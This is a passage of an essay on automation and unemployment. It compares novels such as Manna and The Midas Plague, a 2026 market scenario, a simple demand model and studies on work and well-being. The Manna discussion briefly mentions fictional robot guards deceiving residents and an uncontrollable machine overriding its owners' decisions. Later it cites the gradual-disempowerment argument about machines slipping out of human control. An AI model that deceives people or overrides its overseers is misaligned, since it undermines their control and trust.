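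### Polite guards

Jacob keeps a job longer than most people. He becomes a teacher and then an administrator, until the education department has automated nearly everything. Manna fires him on a Friday afternoon. He has almost no money, no prospect of another job and nobody to stay with. The system already has this information, but a robot asks him about it as a formality and then tells him to board a bus.

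The bus takes Jacob to a dormitory made of Terrafoam, a cheap building material like aerated brick. The dormitories are windowless brown cubes, each built for 76,800 people in five-by-ten-foot rooms. When Jacob arrives, the authorities are adding bunk beds to double that number. The food is acceptable, robots keep the place spotless, and residents may go for walks. If they go too far, two or three robots politely ask them to turn around for their own safety, citing construction, a flash flood or, on one occasion, a rabid dog. Anyone who keeps walking gets an injection and wakes up in bed.

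The excuses are evidently false. A woman from Australia later tells Jacob that the boundary exists because rich people do not want to see homeless people in their cities. The robot guards at Terrafoam deceive the residents on behalf of the people who control the guards, whereas Williamson's humanoids lie to protect their own rule. If obedient automation excludes only machines that deceive their owners, the guards are as obedient as the PC in Cary.

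Voting does not help, because only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot. People also cannot riot as they do in Ilium, because cameras and microphones cover nearly every public space and the authorities jail anyone who even discusses a protest.

Jacob's roommate Burt, who has been there for ten years, doesn't think the rich are unusually wicked. He points out that Jacob grew up with a swimming pool while billions of people lived on a dollar or two a day, and did nothing to help them. Jacob answers that giving up one pool would not have helped anybody in Africa. This doesn't refute Burt, because the owners of the robots could say much the same about one spare bedroom, and so could leave people in the dormitories without hating them.

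The weakest step in this half of the story comes earlier, when tens of millions of people lose their jobs but can still vote. Brain says little about why they do not elect a government that would tax the robots. He mentions a rapid concentration of wealth and terrorist attacks that led to mass surveillance. Those might be enough, but he does not show how they produced this result. Stephen Hawking made the outcome depend on a political contest over redistribution, which *Manna* mostly skips. In 2015, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2015), he wrote that everyone could live in luxury if people shared the wealth that machines produced, or most people could end up miserably poor if the owners successfully lobbied against redistribution.

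### A billion shares

Two women come to Jacob's room with a catalogue and tell him he can leave. Years earlier, his father bought two shares in a corporation called 4GC, each of which entitles one person to live in the Australia Project. The project's founder, Eric Renson, sold a billion shares at $1,000 each. He spent $250 billion of the proceeds on 1.5 million square miles of the outback, and also bought mines and factories for building robots. Australia's citizens later voted to merge the rest of the continent with the project.

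Every resident gets 1,000 credits a week without having to work for them. The project owns the robots, the energy and the recycled raw materials, so credits measure how much of the common supply each person is using. An outfit costs 6 credits, most housing costs between 100 and 500 a week, and many people never spend the full amount.

Residents must accept nine principles. One is that nothing is anonymous. If Jacob walks to a park, the system logs his route, and if somebody looks up the route, it logs that too. Anyone who breaks a rule faces immediate detention and retraining.

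The shares are cheap, but not everyone can get one. The billions of people Burt mentions who live on a dollar or two a day could not have afforded $1,000, and Renson sold enough shares for only a small part of the world. Jacob did nothing to earn his place. He has it because his father distrusted the headset. Burt gets out because Jacob has a spare share, but the people down the corridor have to stay.

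### Whether $600 a head is enough

Renson spent about $600 billion, or $600 per person, on everything a billion people needed to be self-sufficient. If that includes the land, only $350 per person is left for the factories, mines, farms and robots.

Brain's own prices make Renson's $600 billion budget look far too low. It would buy 75 million vision modules at $8,000 each, or one for about every thirteen people, with nothing left for the rest of the robot. In *Robotic Nation FAQ*, Brain proposes paying every American a stipend of $25,000 a year, and Renson's entire budget per person would cover about nine days of it.

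The best defence is that the robots build more robots, so the money has to pay only for the first ones. If productive assets worth $600 per person doubled in value every year, they would be worth $76,800 per person after seven years. Residents would have to wait for their luxuries in the meantime, and the robots would have to make everything needed to build and run them, including chips and power stations. This reading fits the fully automated factories Brain gives Renson, but the women describe the $600 billion as the cost of the whole job.

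Under this defence, the shares matter mainly as a claim on land and ores, which remain scarce even when robots can copy themselves and almost anybody who owns a few can soon have many. Renson's purchase provides just under an acre per person, much of it desert. The defence also makes the dormitories harder to explain. If robots are so cheap that $600 can eventually keep someone in comfort for life, the American rich could house everyone decently at hardly any cost to themselves, and they would have to be even more indifferent than Burt thinks to keep people in dormitories.

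### What a shareholder controls

Owning part of a business usually gives people some of its income and some say in how it is run. Brain describes the income in detail, down to the price of a shirt, but says much less about control.

Jacob has more agency over his own life than Brian had in the supercentre. He can travel, study, do nothing or change his mind. Residents can also act together by pooling credits. Brain explains that several million people who wanted a holiday in orbit got a space elevator this way. Jacob's guide Linda says of the rules, "We make them. Everyone is involved." New arrivals spend nearly a week learning about this, and Jacob has to sign the nine principles, one of which is to obey the rules, before he leaves the dormitory. But the reader never sees a vote, an argument about a rule, or a rule that the residents repeal.

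Brain describes the enforcement much more vividly. Residents have a computer in place of three vertebrae in their necks, which connects their brains to the network and provides calls, films and directions. Robot referees use it to monitor everything a person senses and every muscle movement. In Linda's example, somebody runs at another person with a raised bat, and a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from the muscles and takes over the body before the bat lands. The referees can stop Jacob through this implant, whereas the Terrafoam guards had to walk up to him. Referees also detain people for screaming obscenities in public.

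Linda insists that this system is nothing like Manna, which orders people to scrub toilets for the benefit of the rich, because residents control their own implants and the referees enforce rules that everyone has made. There has been no murder for years, and because everything is recorded, nobody needs to fear a false accusation. Many people might accept that arrangement, especially after a year in cramped welfare housing.

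The residents' safety depends on the rules staying good. A resident can argue against a bad rule but cannot break it, even briefly, to show others what is wrong with it, as people have done by striking or sitting in seats forbidden to them. Anyone who gained control of the referees could stop a billion people from physically resisting. Widerquist expects some readers to fear that somebody will misuse the central computer, and says the book ignores this danger.

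Jacob asks what would stop someone from turning everyone into zombies. Linda replies that the system does not blindly run programs and has a stricter moral code than most people. Her answer deals with hackers, but a system with a moral code that nobody can override might also refuse what the shareholders decide. Williamson's inventor trusted a machine like that and lost control of it.

Purpose seems to be less of a problem. Burt spends all his time in virtual worlds and may eventually have his brain moved to a rack. Linda enjoys bringing people out of the dormitories once a year. Jacob joins a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where people build their own houses, grow food and trade with one another. The village can get around Wanda Hagstrohm's problem because its members agree to do without the machines together, so they really do depend on each other to some extent. Brain says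 that Jacob has never been happier, but experiments with cash payments are a better guide to what people do when they don't have to work.

In *Manna*, shared ownership of the robots completely restores people's livelihoods and gives them wide choice in their private lives. Whether it also gives them power over their society depends on how they make the rules, and Brain says almost nothing about that.

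### Ownership or a regular income

Common ownership may not be the only reason the two countries turn out differently. Australia also has better technology, a founder with good intentions, six weeks of orientation for every newcomer and a population that has agreed to its principles.

Outside the story, Brain proposed something less drastic. In the FAQ he calls himself a capitalist and rejects the suggestion that his plan is socialism, because private citizens would still own the businesses. Owners would keep their robots but share the income through a stipend for everyone, whereas in the novel nobody owns anything. If the FAQ is right, people may not need to own the robots to benefit from them. Brain later posed the same choice, between "perpetual vacation" and welfare dormitories, in *The Second Intelligent Species*.

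By Brain's figures, which imply about 300 million Americans, the stipend would have cost $7.5 trillion a year when the whole economy produced about $10 trillion. He planned to begin with $500 a person and raise the amount over one or two decades as the economy grew. He also made a separate argument that the payments would keep people buying what machines make.

He argues that the stipend would counter what he calls economic coercion. An employer can push wages down when millions of people need a job to survive, but someone with $25,000 a year can refuse. Brian could afford to leave, so the supercentre would have to offer him better pay or make the voice's instructions less exhausting to keep him.

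A stipend lets Brian bargain by refusing work only while the supercentre needs him. Once the vision module arrives, refusing gains him nothing. The stipend then depends on politics, and in Brain's America the people who would pay for it decide who gets on the ballot. Ownership looks safer because shareholders don't have to ask anyone for an allowance.

But a share has value only if somebody with power honours it. Jacob's shares get him out of the dormitory because the robots let him go. Linda's companion explains that they are happy to see him leave because it means one less mouth to feed. If the owners of America had stood to lose anything by his departure, they could have stopped him by claiming that there was a rabid dog in the next zone.

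## The Midas Plague (1954) and a 2026 scenario: who buys what machines make

The people in *Manna*'s dormitories buy nothing, yet the owners of the robots stay rich. A common objection is that this could not last, because companies need customers who earn wages. Frederik Pohl's story *The Midas Plague* and a financial scenario from February 2026 both start from this problem. Pohl imagines a government that makes people consume whatever the machines produce. In the scenario, people can no longer afford to buy what the machines produce, and the economy collapses.

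### Morey Fry falls behind

In Pohl's future, robots and automatic factories make far more than anyone wants, so the government issues ration stamps that require people to use up the goods. People who fall behind get more stamps as a penalty, according to EBSCO's plot summary, *Midas World by Frederik Pohl*. The poorest must consume the most, while the rich are allowed to live simply and work.

Morey Fry, a young designer of amusements, works one day a week and spends the other six consuming. His wife, Cherry, is a judge's daughter, and Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018) explains that her well-off family had very little to consume. The couple can't get through their rations. In the text that *The Best of Frederik Pohl* (1975) reprints, Morey's boss tells him he has used only 51% of his ration for textiles, 67% for food and 30% for entertainment. "Consuming is everybody's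 duty," says the boss. His high rank has earned him an office the size of a phone booth and a bare desk, which Morey envies.

A colleague tells Morey that wives cheat on the budget by giving their husbands the bigger portions. A neighbour set fire to his own house after his daughter left her husband and came home with her ration quota. A man hiding in Morey's shrubs offers him six counterfeit stamps for one real one.

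Morey's job makes the problem worse. He has just designed the K-50 Spin-a-Game, which has more than eighteen thousand moving parts, and he is very proud of it. When he presses a button, a factory a quarter of a mile long starts making the games, and people will have to play with all of them.

In a bar, amid a lot of drunken advice, he gets the idea of having robots do the consuming. He sets it in motion before he passes out, and it makes him a hero.

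### What the quotas do to Morey's freedom

When machines took over production, Morey kept his livelihood but lost most of his work, and he looks forward all week to the one day when he has something to do. The quotas take up his free time too, because he cannot choose to own less, eat less or spend an evening doing nothing. In *Player Piano*, the payroll machines send Edgar Hagstrohm a new appliance whether or not he wants one, but he doesn't have to wear it out. Pohl's class system gives people of higher rank more freedom to consume less, so Morey can hope for a promotion that will bring him fewer possessions and more work.

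Robot consumers give Morey his evenings back without a promotion. They do much less to increase his say over society, because the factories go on making things nobody wants. They also remove the last role people had in the economy. Few people would miss having to wear out trousers, but while the system needed them to do it, they would have caused trouble by refusing en masse.

Pohl took this further in a later story, "The Servant of the People", which he collected with *The Midas Plague* in *Midas World* (1983). In it, robots can vote and outnumber people. Congressman O'Hare is running for re-election against a robot. He keeps his seat because the robot kindly withdraws when it learns that losing his prestigious but superfluous job would break his heart.

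Pohl's narrator offers a comparison more than an explanation for why nobody slows the factories down: plenty is like a habit-forming drug, which a society cannot cut down gradually and might not survive giving up. *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) points out that in a market, unwanted output would lead to bankruptcies, idle plants and falling prices. The premise was not originally Pohl's. LibraryThing's *The Midas Plague* calls the premise not credible and recounts that Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, had offered it to almost all his regular contributors.

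The story makes better sense as satire on selling. Pohl had worked as an advertising copywriter, and *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) quotes M. J. Ryder's argument that Pohl used marketing and psychology to show that people can behave like machines without any machines making them do it.

### A memo from June 2028

In CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), people want to buy the goods but have lost the income to do so. Citrini, an investment research firm, wrote the piece with Alap Shah, who suggested the idea. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The writers call it a scenario, not a prediction.

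The AI in the memo works as advertised. Programmers using it can copy a business software product in weeks, so customers demand discounts. Companies under pressure lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, and many take worse-paid work, which pushes down wages there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Companies that sell to consumers then lose sales and protect their profits by buying more AI. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake".

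One of the memo's invented news items is about ServiceNow, a real company that charges for its software per user. Its clients cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licences. ServiceNow responds by cutting 15% of its own staff and putting the savings into AI. Each company's choice is sensible on its own, but together the cuts reduce the customer base they all depend on.

The layoffs reduce spending sharply because office workers are well paid. In Citrini's account, they hold half of American jobs and drive about 75% of discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. Debt then spreads the damage, because lenders had assumed that software companies' subscribers would keep renewing and that borrowers with $13 trillion of mortgages would keep earning.

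The government also runs short of money, because it mostly taxes people's pay. By early 2028 its receipts are 12% below forecast, just as more households need help. By Citrini's figures, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and in the memo's scenario it drops to 46% over the next four years. Politicians argue over two remedies. One would pay displaced workers directly, partly from a tax on AI computing. The other would give the public a claim on AI's returns and pay households dividends, much like the shares in *Manna*.

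Citrini's best-known phrase is "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Taken literally, this can't be right. The accounts record goods that somebody has bought or that sit in a warehouse as stock, and every sale is income for someone. The memo really describes income that goes to the owners of computing power instead of to employees. (SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* raises the reverse problem, that statistics may miss much of the value AI produces.)

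### The market and the milestones

Citrini posted the memo on a Sunday, and share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. IBM lost about 13% that day, according to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), although one essay is unlikely to explain all of that. The investor Michael Burry, who is famous for pessimism, shared the memo with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." Others replied in the same form, including Bloch, whose *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* began from the same premise and reached the opposite conclusion.

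Some of the memo's early dates have now passed. Citrini had the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, above 30,000 by October 2026. The actual index set a record that month. According to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026), it then fell to 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below the record, which puts the peak near 27,600. Citrini seems to have got the month right but set the level too high.

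The month could easily be a coincidence, because the reasons for the two declines differ. In the memo, shares stay roughly flat that autumn and drop the next year, once laid-off professionals stop spending. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the politics of building data centres.

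Jobs are a better test than share prices. In Citrini's scenario, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier, with about seventeen unemployed people for every ten openings. Even figures like those would not show that AI was responsible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, mentions several years of weak job growth and suggests another cause: companies believe they hired too many people.

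### What the critics said

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote the reply that Lichtenberg describes. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. These figures are good evidence that the collapse had not begun by February, but they cannot rule out what comes later in the memo, where advertisements for software jobs fall sharply in November and December.

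Flight also suggested that the price of computing would slow the replacement of office workers, which would take far more computing power than companies now use. The extra demand would raise the price, and companies would keep a person for any task where computing cost more. Later evidence makes this limit look weaker. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Computing could still become scarce if companies' use of it grew even faster.

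His historical argument, familiar from the post-war boom, is that cheaper goods leave people with money for new wants. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week. He was right about productivity, but people chose to consume more instead of working less. Citrini anticipated this reply and answered that AI is also getting better at the jobs displaced workers would move into.

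*Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper, applied four scenarios of job displacement to American data. The value at risk ranged from $15–18 trillion in the mildest scenario to $62–72 trillion in the harshest. A range this wide shows that the result depends mostly on the assumptions, which are easier to see in a much smaller calculation.

### An economy of 100 units

In a simple example, an economy makes 100 units of goods a year at fixed prices. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners receive 40 and spend 15 on consumption and 25 on new machines, so everything sells. Then machines take over much of the work. Workers now get 20 of every 100 units of income and owners get 80, although the factories can still make 100 units of goods.

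If the owners go on spending 40, total purchases are 60, and firms stop making what they can't sell. Workers' share of the smaller output is 12, so sales fall again, to 52. Each drop is smaller than the last, and output *Y* settles at 50, where *Y* = 40 + 0.2*Y*. The table shows this slump and four ways to avoid it.

| What happens | Workers buy | Owners consume | New machines | Total sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
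| Before automation | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Owners spend no more than before | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Owners consume the extra income | 20 | 55 | 25 | 100 |
| Owners invest the extra income | 20 | 15 | 65 | 100 |
| The government taxes owners 40 and gives it to workers | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
| Companies keep all the profit and trade with each other | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Flight argued that Citrini's scenario works only if wages collapse completely and owners spend none of their income. The second row shows a bad slump under much milder conditions. Owners spend as much as before but leave their extra income idle, so output halves. The same rule would cut output by nearly a fifth if the labour share fell from 56% to 46%, as it does in the memo.

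But the slump has a limit, because the owners' 40 does not depend on wages. If owners also cut investment when sales fell, as companies often do, the slump would be deeper. Owners also seem unlikely to leave so much income idle for ever. In Citrini's example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Half of the $30 million that employees lose goes to AI suppliers, who need chips, buildings and electricity. The company keeps the other half, which it can distribute, invest or put in a bank that lends it to somebody else. In the memo's own scenario, technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres.

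The third and fourth rows show how an economy could run without well-paid workers. Everything still sells, though workers get a third of what they had before, because factories make fewer refrigerators and more yachts, or more robots. In the United States, the top 10% of earners already account for more than half of consumer spending, by Citrini's figures, though many of them live on salaries that AI could threaten.

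Output could also grow. If the machines tripled it to 300, workers' 20% would be 60 units, as much as before. Flight is right that cheaper goods can make people better off even when their share falls, but history suggests that this may take a long time. Friedrich Engels noticed that British output per person was rising in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. Workers would also have much less influence over what the factories make, because they would make a fifth of all purchases instead of three-fifths.

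### Whether owners need customers

Some people find the demand objection reassuring, because it suggests that owners will have to share their income to keep their customers. The table supports this in one case. In the slump, the owners receive 40. With the tax, they receive 80, pay 40 and keep 40. The tax costs them nothing, and everyone else is much better off.

But if the owners have another use for the money, the tax costs them 40 units of yachts or robots. A customer is valuable to a seller only because the customer's money buys something the seller wants. Owners whose machines can make nearly everything they want have little reason to give people money just to sell them goods.

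No company would do this alone, even in a slump. A firm that makes 1% of all goods and raises its wage bill can expect only about 1% of the increase to come back as sales. A government can make every firm contribute at once, so the result depends on politics, as it does in *Manna*.

### After the customers have gone

In the last row of the table, companies sell mainly to other companies. A mine sells ore to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine and to a power station, which supplies electricity to both. Economists count the ore only once, as part of the finished robot, so this trade can absorb the economy's output only if companies keep investing in new or replacement equipment, even though that investment never leads to goods for people.

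"A Disneyland Without Children", a story L Rudolf L published online in 2023, takes this to its limit. Visitors reach a planet where automated industry is still running after the people it served have gone. The title is Nick Bostrom's phrase for a technologically brilliant society with nobody to benefit from it. Some readers objected that the planet's companies would have failed once they had no customers.

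The objection is mistaken as a matter of accounting. Even if the workers' 20 in the last row fell to zero, companies could buy all 100 units from one another. They would need energy, materials and software authorized to spend money, but no consumers. Pohl's robots come close to this, but they use up finished goods to keep the factories busy, whereas these companies would use the output to grow.

A better objection is that the machines would have no reason to keep producing without customers. A factory that makes refrigerators to order should stop when the orders stop. It would continue only if someone had earlier told the company's software to pursue growth or profit without saying who should benefit. A company today might well make that small omission, since profit usually requires pleasing somebody.

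Competition could also favour the companies that made it. Suppose machines earn 10% a year. After twenty-eight years, a company that reinvests everything will be about fourteen times its original size, while one that pays half its earnings to human shareholders will be about four times. The first kind can win even if nobody wants it to. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, calls an economy like this misaligned, though each company in it may still be following the last instruction its owners gave.

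## What losing work does to people who are still provided for

Going by the stories, people would still have two problems even if a government taxed the owners of the machines and paid everyone else enough to live on. They would feel useless, as people with a house, a car and health insurance do in *Player Piano*, and they would have almost no say over what their country does, as in both that novel and *Manna*. These predictions need separate tests, because people can have either problem without the other.

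### A village without its factory

The best-known study of people without work comes from Marienthal, a village of 1,500 people in Lower Austria that lived off a textile factory until it closed in 1929. A team of Viennese psychologists, including Marie Jahoda, Hans Zeisel and Paul Lazarsfeld, published a book about the village in 1933. Only about eighty villagers still had work when the team studied them. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), an early summary, explains that the researchers did not want to turn up as reporters, so they handed out clothing and ran a sewing class, and learned about people's lives along the way.

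The others had more free time than any workers' movement had asked for, but it did them little good. Loans from the village's free library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, according to the American psychologist McMurry. The researchers watched the main street from a window around noon and saw about two-thirds of the men stop at least twice as they walked. One man who was asked to record what he did each hour wrote that he went out to the field to avoid his wife's questions about lunch. For the rest of the morning, he wrote only that midday came around in the meantime.

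The women still had housework and kept to a timetable. Several wanted to go back to the mill, even though working there had kept them up half the night with chores. They wanted the wages, but they also missed having company. Wanda Hagstrohm is worse off in one respect, because machines do her chores too.

Marienthal is a poor test of the stories because its people were not provided for. They lived on about one schilling a day each, and most ate meat once a week at best, usually horse. Their relief payments shrank the longer they were out of work. Poorer villagers also tended to have lower morale. Those Lazarsfeld classed as unbroken, who still made plans, had 34 schillings a month on average, and those he classed as broken had 23. The village had lost its livelihood and its purpose together, so nobody can tell how much of the misery came from each. Some of the most energetic people had also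 emigrated before the researchers arrived. The gloom was not complete, since the theatre club put on four productions in the year the factory closed and ten the year after.

### What a job supplies besides pay

Jahoda later developed a theory from what she had seen. People take jobs to earn money, but a job also gives them five things that nobody set out to provide: a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a part in some collective purpose, a recognised status, and pressure to be active. She thought hobbies could supplement these but rarely replace them, because people find it hard to keep up a routine that nothing compels them to follow. If she was right, a guaranteed income makes these five things harder to maintain, because it removes the compulsion to work.

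Paul, Scholl and colleagues combined 106 studies to test the theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023). The table's middle column shows the gap between employed and unemployed people in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. The last column shows how strongly each item is linked to mental health when the other five stay the same.

| What a job supplies | Gap between employed and unemployed | Separate link with mental health |
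|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Jahoda was right that money only partly explains how losing work affects mental health. But she expected it to matter little in a modern welfare state, and it has the strongest link to mental health of the six factors. Together, the six account for only 19% of the variation in mental health. It is also uncertain which causes which, because a depressed person may well describe the same day as emptier.

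Hardly anyone disputes that unemployed people have worse mental health on average. In Paul and Moser (2009), *Unemployment impairs mental health*, a review of more than 300 studies, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap unemployment causes. Paul and Moser concluded from longitudinal studies and natural experiments that unemployment does cause distress. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (2022), which pooled 29 studies that followed people over time, found preliminary evidence that losing a job makes people unhappy and that unhappiness makes people more likely to lose their jobs. Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, were more sceptical. They examined 327 results, covering physical as well as mental health, and found a small average effect that was closer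 to zero in studies that dealt properly with causation.

Reviews conflict on whether money removes the harm of losing work. Paul and Moser found less harm in countries that protect the unemployed well. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a review of 104 studies, found that the size of unemployment benefits made no difference. Benefits usually pay less than a wage and eventually run out, so neither result shows how people would fare on a permanent income as large as their old pay. A better test would give some people a job and others the same money without one.

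### The same money with and without a job

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues ran that test in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022). About 780,000 Rohingya had fled there from ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh bars them from formal employment. Only 11% of the study's participants had worked in the previous month, and 78% screened positive for depression.

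The researchers recruited 745 adults in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned each block to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a five-minute survey each week. People in the work group also worked, on average three days a week. Four times a day they walked around their block and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, such as napping, eating or sitting at a tea stall. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed the information to provide better services.

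| Group | Blocks | Weekly pay | Change in well-being compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | – |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Work | 83 | 450 taka on average | +0.21 |

The well-being index combines depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and people's sense of control and stability. Having the job raised the index more than three times as much as receiving the same money without work. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.26 gap at the start between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who had not. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is hard to fake a good result to please an employer. Some of the benefit remained six weeks after the job ended.

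The workers knew what the job was worth to them. When the eight weeks were over, about 70% agreed to work another week for nothing. Most of these, 55% of all workers, still chose the unpaid job when they could have had 200 taka for answering a short survey instead. That was about as much as the average refugee had in savings. (The published abstract by Hussam and colleagues puts the share willing to give up cash at 66%.)

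The trial gave only partial support to Jahoda's theory. A calendar showing the days of work in advance made no difference to well-being, and the job added hardly any conversations. The clearest change was in how people rated their value to their families. Men rated themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received the same money without working, while women rated themselves higher in both cases. Edgar Hagstrohm tells his wife that he is no good to anybody, and the men who received only the cash probably felt something similar.

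But he would be puzzled by how much the job helped them. Recording naps for an aid organisation is not obviously more useful than painting undercoats for the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, and Vonnegut's road gang gets only pay from its work. Perhaps the refugees valued the job because it was new, or because someone had explained what it was for. Eight weeks is too short to show whether they would have felt the same after five years. The researchers warn against applying the result to other places, and a camp of people who have survived mass killing is very different from a rich country with robots. Still, the trial is the best evidence for the stories' psychological claim, because it separates the effect of the work from the effect of the money.

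### One day a week

The refugees got this benefit from about seven and a half hours of work a week. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde and colleagues, 2019) suggests that few people need much more. The British study followed more than 70,000 people of working age between 2009 and 2018. When people with no paid work took a job of eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and working longer brought no clear further gain. The researchers did not assign the jobs at random, so some people may have started work because they were already feeling better.

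If eight hours of work a week is enough, a society could cut a forty-hour week by four-fifths and keep most of the psychological benefit, provided it shared out the remaining work. Morey Fry in *The Midas Plague* already works only one day a week, and his trouble comes from the other six days.

Sharing work this thinly is difficult, though. Employers usually prefer one trained person to five who each work one day a week, and a surgeon might lose skill on such a schedule. Sharing also helps only while there is work left to share.

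### Retirees, lottery winners and recipients of cash

Retired people don't fit Jahoda's theory well. Paul and colleagues found that they lack the five things she says work provides almost as badly as unemployed people do, and have even less social contact. Yet retirement seems to do people good, or at least no harm. *Is retirement good for your health?* (Van der Heide and colleagues, 2013), a review of 22 studies that followed people over time, found strong evidence that retiring improves mental health.

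Retirees are better off financially than the unemployed, which must be part of the explanation. They also keep most of their status. In the figures from Paul and colleagues, retirees score only 0.16 standard deviations below employed people on status, while unemployed people score 0.94 below.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb studied Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement, so that their status changed but their days and incomes changed little. These people became markedly more satisfied with their lives, while people who retired from a job showed little change. The economists' explanation is that society expects a man of fifty-five to work but does not expect it of a pensioner, so not working no longer counts as a failure.

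Swedish lottery winners, who could afford to work less, cut their earnings only modestly (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017). *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, although the prizes did much less for their day-to-day happiness and mental health.

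The largest American cash trial points in a similar direction. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty level, according to ACF, the US government's agency for children and families. Those who got the larger sum worked one to two hours a week less than the others and spent more time on leisure. OpenResearch, as quoted by Futurism, reported that stress and mental distress fell significantly in the first year but that the improvement had faded by the second and third.

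So extra money does not make most people give up work or become unable to cope. But nearly all of these people could still have a job if they wanted one. Twelve thousand dollars a year is too little for most Americans to live on, and most lottery prizes are too small to replace a lifetime's wages. Retirees and lottery winners are evidence against the idea that free time is harmful in itself, but we can learn little from them about people for whom no job exists.

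### When nobody else works either

An unemployed person in a working society stays home while his neighbours go out in the morning, is poorer than they are, and may suspect that they look down on him. These comparisons would disappear if machines did all the work and everyone had a decent income. Anita Proteus hopes for roughly this when she expects people to get used to the machines.

Some evidence supports her view. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when more people in their region or household were also out of work. The German pensioners are further evidence, because they felt better once nobody expected them to work.

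Evidence from Marienthal and the refugee camps counts against her view. In both places hardly anyone had a job, so few people could feel left behind by their neighbours. Yet most people in Marienthal were resigned, and in the camps a few hours of work improved people's mood. One can reply that both populations still held their old expectations. The men in the camps had grown up believing that a husband should provide for his family, and about two years in a camp would not change that. This evidence fits Lasher's view in *Player Piano*, that the need to be useful comes from upbringing, about as well as it fits his movement's view that the need comes from human nature. Deciding between the two would require evidence from a generation that had never expected to work.

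Retirement may also be a misleading model for such a generation. People respect pensioners partly because they worked for forty years, and many pensioners look after grandchildren whose parents are at work. In a society without jobs, people could not have earned their rest by working, and those who got bored could not take a job, as bored pensioners often can.

### What would be left to do

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should be glad to lose their jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people who do it and is getting worse, since employers control more of their workers' time and offer less security. He is more worried about automation outside work. If machines make the scientific discoveries and solve the social problems, people may enjoy the results without having contributed to them, and he considers achieving such things an important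 part of a good life.

Danaher's preferred solution is for people to live more as they do when they play games. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would take no skill. Inside a game, a person's own skill still decides the result, however clever the machines outside it are. Danaher broadly counts crafts and many other pursuits as games. He prefers such a life to one in which people merge with machines to keep up with them.

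Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. But when the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Williamson's Gay Underhill gives up the violin for the same reason. Perhaps people who play for pleasure can ignore the machines more easily than people who want to be the best in the world, and most people could never be the best at anything.

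Games give people only half of a purpose, because nobody else needs the result. Opponents and team-mates need one another, but only because they have agreed to play.

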